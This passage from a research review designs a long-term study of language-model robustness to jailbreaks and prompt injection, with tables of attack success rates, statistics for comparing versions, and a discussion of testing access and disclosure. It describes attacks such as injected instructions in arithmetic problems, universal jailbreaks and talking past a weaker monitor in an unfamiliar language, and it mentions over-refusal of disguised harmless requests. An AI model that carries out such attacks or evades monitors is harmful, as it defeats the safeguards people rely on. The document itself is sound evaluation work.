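Reasoning time is one of the easiest explanations to isolate, because testers can change it without changing the model's weights. Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems containing an attacker's instructions, such as to answer 42 whatever the question. The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning helped less consistently with harmful requests, because attackers could find wordings that made it unclear whether an answer broke the rules.

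*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in open models by setting limits of 100 to 16,000 tokens on their reasoning. Other researchers have switched reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of attacks or harmful requests that succeeded, judged by the final answer or action.

| Model and test | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
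|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, prompt injection (Wu and colleagues) | about 65% | about 25% |
| QwQ-32B, extracting a secret from the prompt (Wu and colleagues) | about 40% | about 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, harmful requests (Wu and colleagues) | about 30% | about 30% |
| Qwen3 8B, harmful requests (Latif and colleagues) | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, harmful requests (Latif and colleagues) | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen-Flash, prompt injection in banking tasks (*Structural Template Injection*) | 33.3% | 66.0% |

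Extra reasoning had opposite effects in the two prompt injection studies. Wu and colleagues had told the models to ignore instructions in the data, and extra reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply that rule. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026), the source of the Qwen-Flash figures, attributes the increase to the model becoming better at carrying out the attacker's goal but not at recognising the attack. Training probably influences which effect is stronger. In Anthropic's corrected computer-use tests, for example, reasoning made Opus 5 much more robust.

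Results for harmful requests also conflict. Latif and colleagues found more harmful answers when reasoning was turned on in all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested, although the increase for the 8-billion-parameter model could be due to chance. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model riskier but mid-sized ones safer. The two studies used different prompts and scoring, which may explain the disagreement.

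Robustness also depends on whether the attacker can read the model's reasoning. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, the robustness of one 14-billion-parameter model to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. Each additional token is another chance to write something harmful, so the risk grows with length much as it does over repeated attempts. A harmful passage in the reasoning doesn't always help the attacker, though, because in a prompt injection the attacker usually needs the model to act.

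Switching off a hybrid model's reasoning mode doesn't completely stop it from reasoning. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3 8B still wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per problem on a maths test with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Tests that compare the two modes may therefore understate the effect of reasoning on robustness.

### Image input, mixture-of-experts and compression

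Attackers can also alter an image's pixels so that a model misreads it. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that images designed to fool Google's Bard also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time when it used the most reasoning. In their own tests on an open model, InternVL 3.5, extra reasoning added little robustness at first, but helped much more after they trained the model's image encoder on altered images. They conclude that reasoning is useful only if a model can already follow instructions when its input is under attack.

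Both versions of InternVL accept images, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding image input weakens a model against attacks in text. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), Llama 3.2's 11-billion-parameter vision model lost more accuracy than its text-only relatives in several runs, but it was also larger. The Gemma results don't answer the question either, because the weakest and strongest generations both accept images.

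A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, while a dense model uses all its weights for every token. *SafeRBench* found that reasoning made a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model riskier, but that model was also the largest in the comparison, with 235 billion weights. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned two models closer in size, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3 30B-A3B and the dense Qwen3 32B, and found that they lost their refusals to a similar extent. These two models may still have differed in training, so a proper test would use the same training data and safety training for both types.

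The effect of compression would be easier to isolate, because a tester can run the same attacks on one model at two levels of numerical precision. Latif and colleagues ran the two larger Qwen3 models in compressed form and the two smaller ones at higher precision, so comparing those groups can't separate the effect of compression from that of size.

### Filters and other outer defences

Developers can isolate the effect of outer safeguards by switching them off. VentureBeat describes a computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 in which switching them off raised the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts from 57.1% to 78.6%. These percentages match 8 and 11 out of 14 scenarios, so the difference is probably only three scenarios.

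The same defence may help one model and not another. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested a defence that rewords each prompt before the model answers it. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B. The rise on Mistral is a difference of only two prompts out of 20, and the judge had known faults. A simple reminder to behave safely lowered the rate by 40 percentage points on both models.

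### How well each explanation is isolated

| Explanation, best isolated first | Best-controlled comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Same model with filters on and off | Few scenarios, and the effect varies by model |
| Reasoning time | Same weights with different reasoning settings | "Off" does not stop all reasoning |
| Training | Same architecture with different data, pretraining runs or adversarial training | Small models |
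| Size | Pythia models trained on the same text | Old models without safety training |
| Image input | Finished models | Size and training also differ |
| Mixture-of-experts | Finished models | Training, and often size, may also differ |

For current chatbots, the evidence on size also comes only from comparing finished products, as does the evidence on gaps between developers, such as the 17-fold gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the prompt injection competition. Training is the most plausible main cause of such gaps, because OLMo 3 models with identical architecture but different training varied even more. But the OLMo 3 tests used plain harmful requests, and only the developers of the chatbots could test the effect of training on their own models with everything else held fixed.

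## How a coordinated tracking study would be designed

Most studies so far leave some doubt about what caused a change in robustness. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5, Anthropic changed its benchmark between system cards, and Mitra ran too few searches to reach statistical significance. Researchers in a coordinated study could avoid these problems by agreeing in advance on what stays the same in every round of testing, what changes, and how to measure the effect of changes to the test itself.

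### Controls and pinned versions

Every round would include several open-weight models that the testers run on their own machines. These models never change, so if the success rate of attacks on them rises between January and July by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the test. The attacker may have improved, the judge may have become more lenient, or the software may have a fault.

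Testers need to archive the weights, the tokenizer, the formatting template and the software that runs the model, and record its numerical precision, because all of these can affect the result. Renting the same model from a hosting company is not a safe substitute, because hosts sometimes change what they serve, as Chauvin and colleagues found.

The controls should also differ in robustness. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that open-weight models are particularly hard to protect. The study can't detect an improvement in an attacker using a control that the attacker already breaks nearly every time, or a decline using one that blocks almost everything.

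For hosted models, testers would use dated snapshots and record the host, the date, the reasoning setting and the model name returned with each answer. They would run a lightweight change detector throughout the round. If it detects a change partway through, they would analyse the results from before and after the change separately.

### A private anchor set

An anchor set is a group of test items that stays the same in every round. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), writing in *RADE* about evaluating deployed systems, recommend testing each update on both an anchor set and a fresh set. The anchor set makes rounds comparable, and the fresh set helps show whether an improvement extends beyond familiar items.

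The testers should choose the anchor items before they see any results from the models they plan to track, and develop the attacks on other models. They also need items of varying difficulty. When Chang and colleagues tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on twelve small models, 4.7% of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7% worked at most one time in ten on every model. Such prompts show little about how models differ, but a few are still useful. If an attack that always works fails on a control, the test is probably broken. Attacks that have never worked can reveal a serious decline in robustness if they start working.

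The test set has to be private, because a developer could train a model on published items. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has more than 24,000 safety prompts per language, divided into a public practice set and a private test set (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). Even a private set leaks a little with use, because testing a hosted model means sending the items to the company that runs it.

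To detect leakage, testers can randomly divide the anchor set into a working part, which they use every round, and several sealed parts, which they open one at a time. Suppose the attack success rate on the working part falls from 12% for the old version to 4% for the new one, but on a newly opened sealed part it falls only from 12% to 10%. If the parts are large enough to rule out chance, the developer has probably trained the new version on the working items or on something very similar.

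### New attacks at a fixed cost

Each round would also include a set of recently collected attacks, which testers would run unchanged on the old version, the new version and the controls. They would replace these attacks after a few rounds, because developers would have had time to train against them.

The research organisation FAR.AI already does something similar. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks assembled from 67 known techniques. The team made 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced tester designed another 500. A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks.

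| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier versions. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many or more in the other four areas. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, so the test can't show whether OpenAI's next version was more robust. A study that tracks the strongest models therefore needs attacks that still sometimes succeed against them.

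Attackers that learn from the target's replies are more likely to succeed, but Timm and colleagues left them out because running them on every request would have cost too much. A coordinated study could run them on a smaller sample of requests, with at least four independent searches per version. It should fix the attacking model, the number of attempts and the amount of computation, because a fixed dollar budget alone would buy more attempts whenever prices fell. It should also report the cost in dollars.

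A tracking study could also measure the expert time needed to break each version. In the comparison behind its 40-fold figure, AISI broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the later one. The study would need several teams of similar experience, because the time a single search takes depends heavily on luck. Some teams should start with the old version and others with the new one, since what they learn on whichever version they attack first will speed up their work on the other.

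### Bridging runs

The attacker, the judge and the benchmark will all need replacing eventually. A bridging run applies the old and new test setups to the same model, so that testers can see how much the setup alone changes the result. For example, if testers adopted a stronger attacker between two model versions, they would run both the old and new attackers on the same version.

| | Old attacker | New attacker |
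|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 10% | 18% |
| Version 2 | not tested | 12% |

Without the bridging run, the testers would compare 10% with 12% and conclude that version 2 was less robust. The bridging run shows that the new attacker breaks version 1 more often than version 2 (18% against 12%). Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did not include a bridging run.

The change measured in a bridging run can't be used to convert other models' results. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version of its attacker Shade, the success rate in Anthropic's coding tests rose about 34-fold against Opus 5 and 65-fold against Sonnet 5. Multiplying an old result for a third model by either number would be little better than guessing. Testers should therefore run the new setup on every older version that is still available, and start a new series of results for the rest.

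Replacing a judge is easier, because testers can save all the responses and have the new judge score them, even after the developer has retired the model that wrote them. Nguyen and colleagues point out that judges can be compared fairly only if they score the same saved responses.

Testers should also change one part of a judge at a time. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods on two human-labelled datasets and uses the same model for every method that needs a general-purpose one, so differences in the results come from the methods rather than the models. A study that replaces both the judge's instructions and its underlying model would also need to score the saved responses with the new instructions on the old model.

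### Checking the judge by hand

People should label a sample of responses from each version without knowing which version wrote them. Timm and colleagues labelled 600 responses, with two people independently labelling a fifth of them. The automated judge's labels matched the final labels 89.0% of the time. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

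If the judge missed successful attempts at the same rate everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score above the 75% threshold. The leaderboard may therefore miss some reliable jailbreaks. The labelled responses also came from Grok 4.3 but not Grok 4.5, so the comparison between the two relies on the judge making similar errors on both. In the test of MLCommons' judges, the judges tended to make the opposite error, marking safe responses as unsafe.

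A simple random sample of responses for human review is inefficient when attacks rarely work. In Franco's persuasion test of Fable 5, the judges confirmed 33 successes in 7,826 attempts. People could read all 33 in an afternoon, but finding successes that the judges missed is much harder. If people read 400 of the remaining responses and found no success, up to about 0.75% of the rest could still be successes, at 95% confidence. That would be about 58 responses, more than the judges had confirmed. People should therefore read more of the responses on which the judges disagreed and a smaller random sample of the others. The analysis then has to weight the two groups to correct for the uneven sampling.

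### Harmless requests and outer filters

A model can score well in a jailbreak test by refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak. Maple and colleagues warn of this in their account of MLCommons' benchmark, in which each model receives each harmful request both plainly and in disguise. Across eight open-weight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for disguised ones. But three of the five largest systems gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests. They may have reacted to the disguise instead of the harmful content, or failed to understand the request.

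Testers can separate these explanations by putting harmless requests in the same disguises. A model that refuses a disguised request for a soup recipe is reacting to the disguise, while one that answers with nonsense probably failed to interpret the request. The study should also include undisguised harmless requests on sensitive subjects, such as how to store chemicals safely, to show whether an update made the model refuse too often in ordinary use.

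Testers should run the main tests both with and without the model's outer filters, and record which model wrote each answer. This would separate the model's own robustness from that of the filters, which a developer could remove the following week. A developer who upgraded the main model but kept an old monitoring model could also make the whole system easier to attack. AISI describes how an attacker might talk to a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitor doesn't understand.

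Outsiders usually can't turn off the filters on a hosted model, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, could help them test models with fewer safeguards. Companies that sign it agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one are exempt. The benchmark comparison required for this exemption covers abilities, not resistance to attack. The company must also know of no difference that would materially increase the risk, but it might not know of a loss of robustness that it hasn't tested for.

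### How many attempts are enough

The number of attempts needed depends mostly on the size of the difference that testers want to detect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent attempts per version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

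Telling apart Franco's overall rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, 5.76% and 2.72%, takes:

n = 7.84 × (0.0543 + 0.0265) / 0.0304² ≈ 685

Telling a rate of 2.6% from one of 2.0% takes about 9,800 attempts per version, 14 times as many, because the difference is only a fifth as large. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had these rates on the July edition of the Gray Swan benchmark, which had only 1,130 attacks. The formula doesn't apply exactly to a score based on 15 attempts per scenario, but the order of the two models is clearly uncertain.

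### Why repeated attempts count for less

The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which isn't true of repeated attempts on the same request. Suppose 5 of 100 requests always break a model and the other 95 never do. Trying each request once gives 5 successes in 100 attempts, and trying each one 100 times gives 500 in 10,000. The second test has 100 times as many attempts but provides no more information about how the model would handle other requests.

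Most cases are less extreme. Let m be the number of attempts on each request, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attempts on the same request. ρ is 0 if the attempts are independent and 1 if they always have the same result. The total number of attempts, N, is then worth only this many independent ones:

effective attempts = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The smooth curve fitted to Gemini 3 Pro's results on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark implies a ρ of 1/9. With 100 attempts per scenario, the divisor is 1 + 99/9 = 12, so they are worth about eight independent attempts. The table shows what it would take to match 685 independent attempts if ρ were 1/9.

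| Attempts per request | Requests needed | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 685 | 685 |
| 10 | 137 | 1,370 |
| 100 | 83 | 8,300 |

Testers would need at least 77 different requests, no matter how often they repeat each one. Repetition helps measure what a persistent attacker can achieve, but adding new requests is a more efficient way to make an average rate more precise.

### Comparing the same attacks on both versions

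Running the same attacks on both versions makes the comparison more sensitive, because differences in difficulty between attacks largely cancel out. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the attacks whose outcome changed.

In the earlier example of 1,000 stored attacks, the ASR fell from 10% to 7%, with 70 positive flips (gains) and 40 negative flips (losses). If the update made no overall difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The test statistic is:

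χ² = (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 ≈ 8.18

The paired test gives a p-value of about 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. An unpaired test comparing 100 successes out of 1,000 with 70 out of 1,000 would give a p-value of 0.016. Pairing also reduces the number of attacks a study needs. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7% with 80% power would take about 1,350 attacks per version without pairing and about 940 with it, if the outcomes changed in the same proportions as here.

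McNemar's test measures only the net change. With 70 gains and 70 losses, the statistic would be zero even though 140 attacks changed outcome, so testers should report both counts. Abbas and colleagues suggest also reporting the share of items whose outcome changed, which is 11% in the example. They note that a high share is not in itself a failure, and that the measure misses changes within a category, such as a harmful answer that becomes more detailed.

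The test also treats the 1,000 attacks as independent. If they are 20 disguised versions of each of 50 requests, the uncertainty is larger than the test indicates. Testers can estimate it by resampling whole requests, as Li and colleagues did with their scenarios.

Repeated rounds of testing also produce false alarms. Tracking ten models through twelve rounds a year would produce about six false alarms at the 5% significance level, even if no model changed. Testers can limit the problem by naming the main comparison in advance and rechecking any surprising result on new requests before they announce it.

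### When to test again

Developers change their systems too often for testers to run a full round of tests after every change. The European Commission's code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations, and some models change again within that time. Testers therefore need rules for when a small test is enough.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger that would require a developer to act after a change. The last column of the table adapts their system to a tracking study.

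| Trigger | What sets it off | Developer's duty | Response in a tracking study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in ability or in refusals on a fixed set of tests, or a new dangerous ability | Full re-evaluation | Full round, including fresh attacks |
| Drift | A shift in the model's answers beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation | Anchor set within a week, then a full round if the results have changed |
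| Component | A new system prompt, filter, router, tool, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Record the change publicly within a fixed period | Anchor set and harmless requests within two weeks, plus fresh attacks after a tokenizer change |

Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations. A tracking study could set its own by repeatedly testing the unchanging controls and measuring how much the results vary by chance. The other two triggers will often have to come before the capability trigger, because nobody knows that a model's refusals have changed until someone tests them.

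The EU code already obliges the companies that sign it to reassess a model after some changes. They must update the model's risk report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety has been materially undermined. Possible grounds include further post-training, new tools and more computing power for answering requests. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The company must give the EU's AI Office access to an updated report within five business days of its approval.

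These rules wouldn't replace a public tracking study. The company judges whether a change is material, the full reports go to the AI Office, and the company must publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code also concentrates on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so a model could become much easier to use for ordinary fraud without triggering a new report.

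A reasonable schedule would combine these triggers with fixed dates. Testers would run a full round on each new snapshot within about a month of its release. Every three months, they would run the anchor set and the rotating attacks on all tracked models and controls, even if no one had reported a change. When a developer announced a model's retirement, they would run a final full round while they could still compare the old version with its successor.

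### Who could run the study

Several organisations already do part of this work.

| Organisation | What it runs now | What is missing for tracking |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Private tests and expert attacks, with research on more than 30 leading systems | Mostly combined results without model names |
| MLCommons | 264 harmful requests and eleven reported attacks on eight open-weight systems | Closed models, agents and conversations of more than one turn |
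| FAR.AI | 1,500 attack combinations on named commercial models | Attacks that adapt to the target |
| Academic groups | Separate studies, such as those by Mitra and by Liu and colleagues | Steady funding and access without filters |

AISI is best placed to do the sensitive work. It cooperates with leading developers, employs experts in dangerous subjects and has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. But its public report describes general trends, and AISI deliberately avoided comparing particular models or developers in it. Customers deciding whether to install an upgrade need results for named versions, and publishing these could make developers less willing to cooperate.

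MLCommons is better suited to maintaining common rules over many years. Its AILuminate benchmarks have 59,624 test prompts and have covered 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Its jailbreak benchmark is less developed. MLCommons removed the names of the tested systems from the results page for an earlier edition, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, so outsiders can't use those results as a baseline. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all of which develop language models, helped write the new edition. A tracking study would have to prevent anyone who works on a tested model from seeing the private items.

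FAR.AI comes closest to what the study needs, because it names the models, uses the same attacks on each and plans to add new models as they appear. Academic groups are the most likely to invent new attacks and publish their methods, but their research projects often end when the funding runs out.

Organizations could divide the work according to these strengths. A body such as MLCommons could keep the anchor set, the controls and the rules for counting successes. Government institutes could test the most dangerous subjects and the versions without filters. FAR.AI and academic groups could supply the rotating attacks. A group that had not designed the test could recheck a sample of the results.

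### Cost and retired models

Running every attack on every request quickly becomes impractical. Trying all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations on its 360 harmful requests would take 540,000 attempts per model, not counting follow-up questions. Timm and colleagues instead used three stages, testing each combination on a few requests first and running only the successful ones on the full set. A tracking study could do the same, but it would have to repeat the first stage on each version, because testing only the combinations that worked on the old version would miss weaknesses introduced by the update.

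Testers can also use cheap, small tests to decide where to spend money on larger ones. Running 1,000 paired attacks and 1,000 harmless requests on both versions takes 4,000 attempts, which is enough to detect a fairly large change. Testers can save the 9,800 attempts per version for cases where a difference of half a point would affect a decision.

Retired models are harder to track, although testers can sometimes gain time by using another host. Abraham and Bucknall found that Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock planned to offer it for another 143 days. The other host may use different filters, so testers should compare results from both services before the first one closes.

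Once no host offers version 1, testers can still compare it with version 3 indirectly by combining earlier comparisons of version 1 with version 2 and of version 2 with version 3. The uncertainty grows with each comparison added to the chain. If each has an independent margin of error of 2 percentage points, a chain of four has a margin of √4 × 2 = 4 points. A long chain can therefore show only large trends, which is another reason to keep open-weight controls that no one can withdraw.

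### Permission to test

Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample have terms of service that may restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibits it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and they could interpret this to cover some tests. Abraham and Bucknall cite Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's API access in July 2025, reportedly in part because of concerns about benchmarking. That dispute was between competitors, so it doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way, but the wording of such terms can still discourage researchers.

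Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith testing for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer. The EU code already contains narrower protection. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing private data. They also promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, which reduces the risk of leakage.

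The companies choose which evaluators these promises cover, under criteria that they publish themselves, so a researcher who simply opens an account may have no protection. Companies that haven't signed the code haven't made these promises. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by demanding access to them. The Commission could use this power to check a suspicious result, but the power doesn't give outside researchers access.

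### Publishing results without publishing attacks

Publishing every successful attack would help other researchers check a study's work, but it would also help people who want to misuse the models. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts, templates and code, but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers inspect the evidence. FAR.AI shared full transcripts privately with the affected developers. According to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it also deliberately held back some attacks.

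Keeping the anchor set secret makes errors harder to find, and outsiders can't be sure that the set stayed the same. The study could address the second problem by publishing a cryptographic hash of the set before the first round. The hash reveals nothing useful about the items, but an auditor who later receives them can use it to confirm that nobody has altered them. The study could also publish the number of attempts, successes, gains and losses for each type of attack and harm, along with the exact versions of the model, attacker and judge.

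Developers should hear about a serious weakness before the public does, but they shouldn't be able to suppress the result. Under the EU code, a company can't normally delay an evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. It can ask for longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A tracking study could adopt the same limit for publishing attack success rates and release most attacks only after retiring them from the rotating set. It should never release working attacks that elicit instructions for making weapons, because an attack that a new version blocks may still work on an older model that anyone can download.
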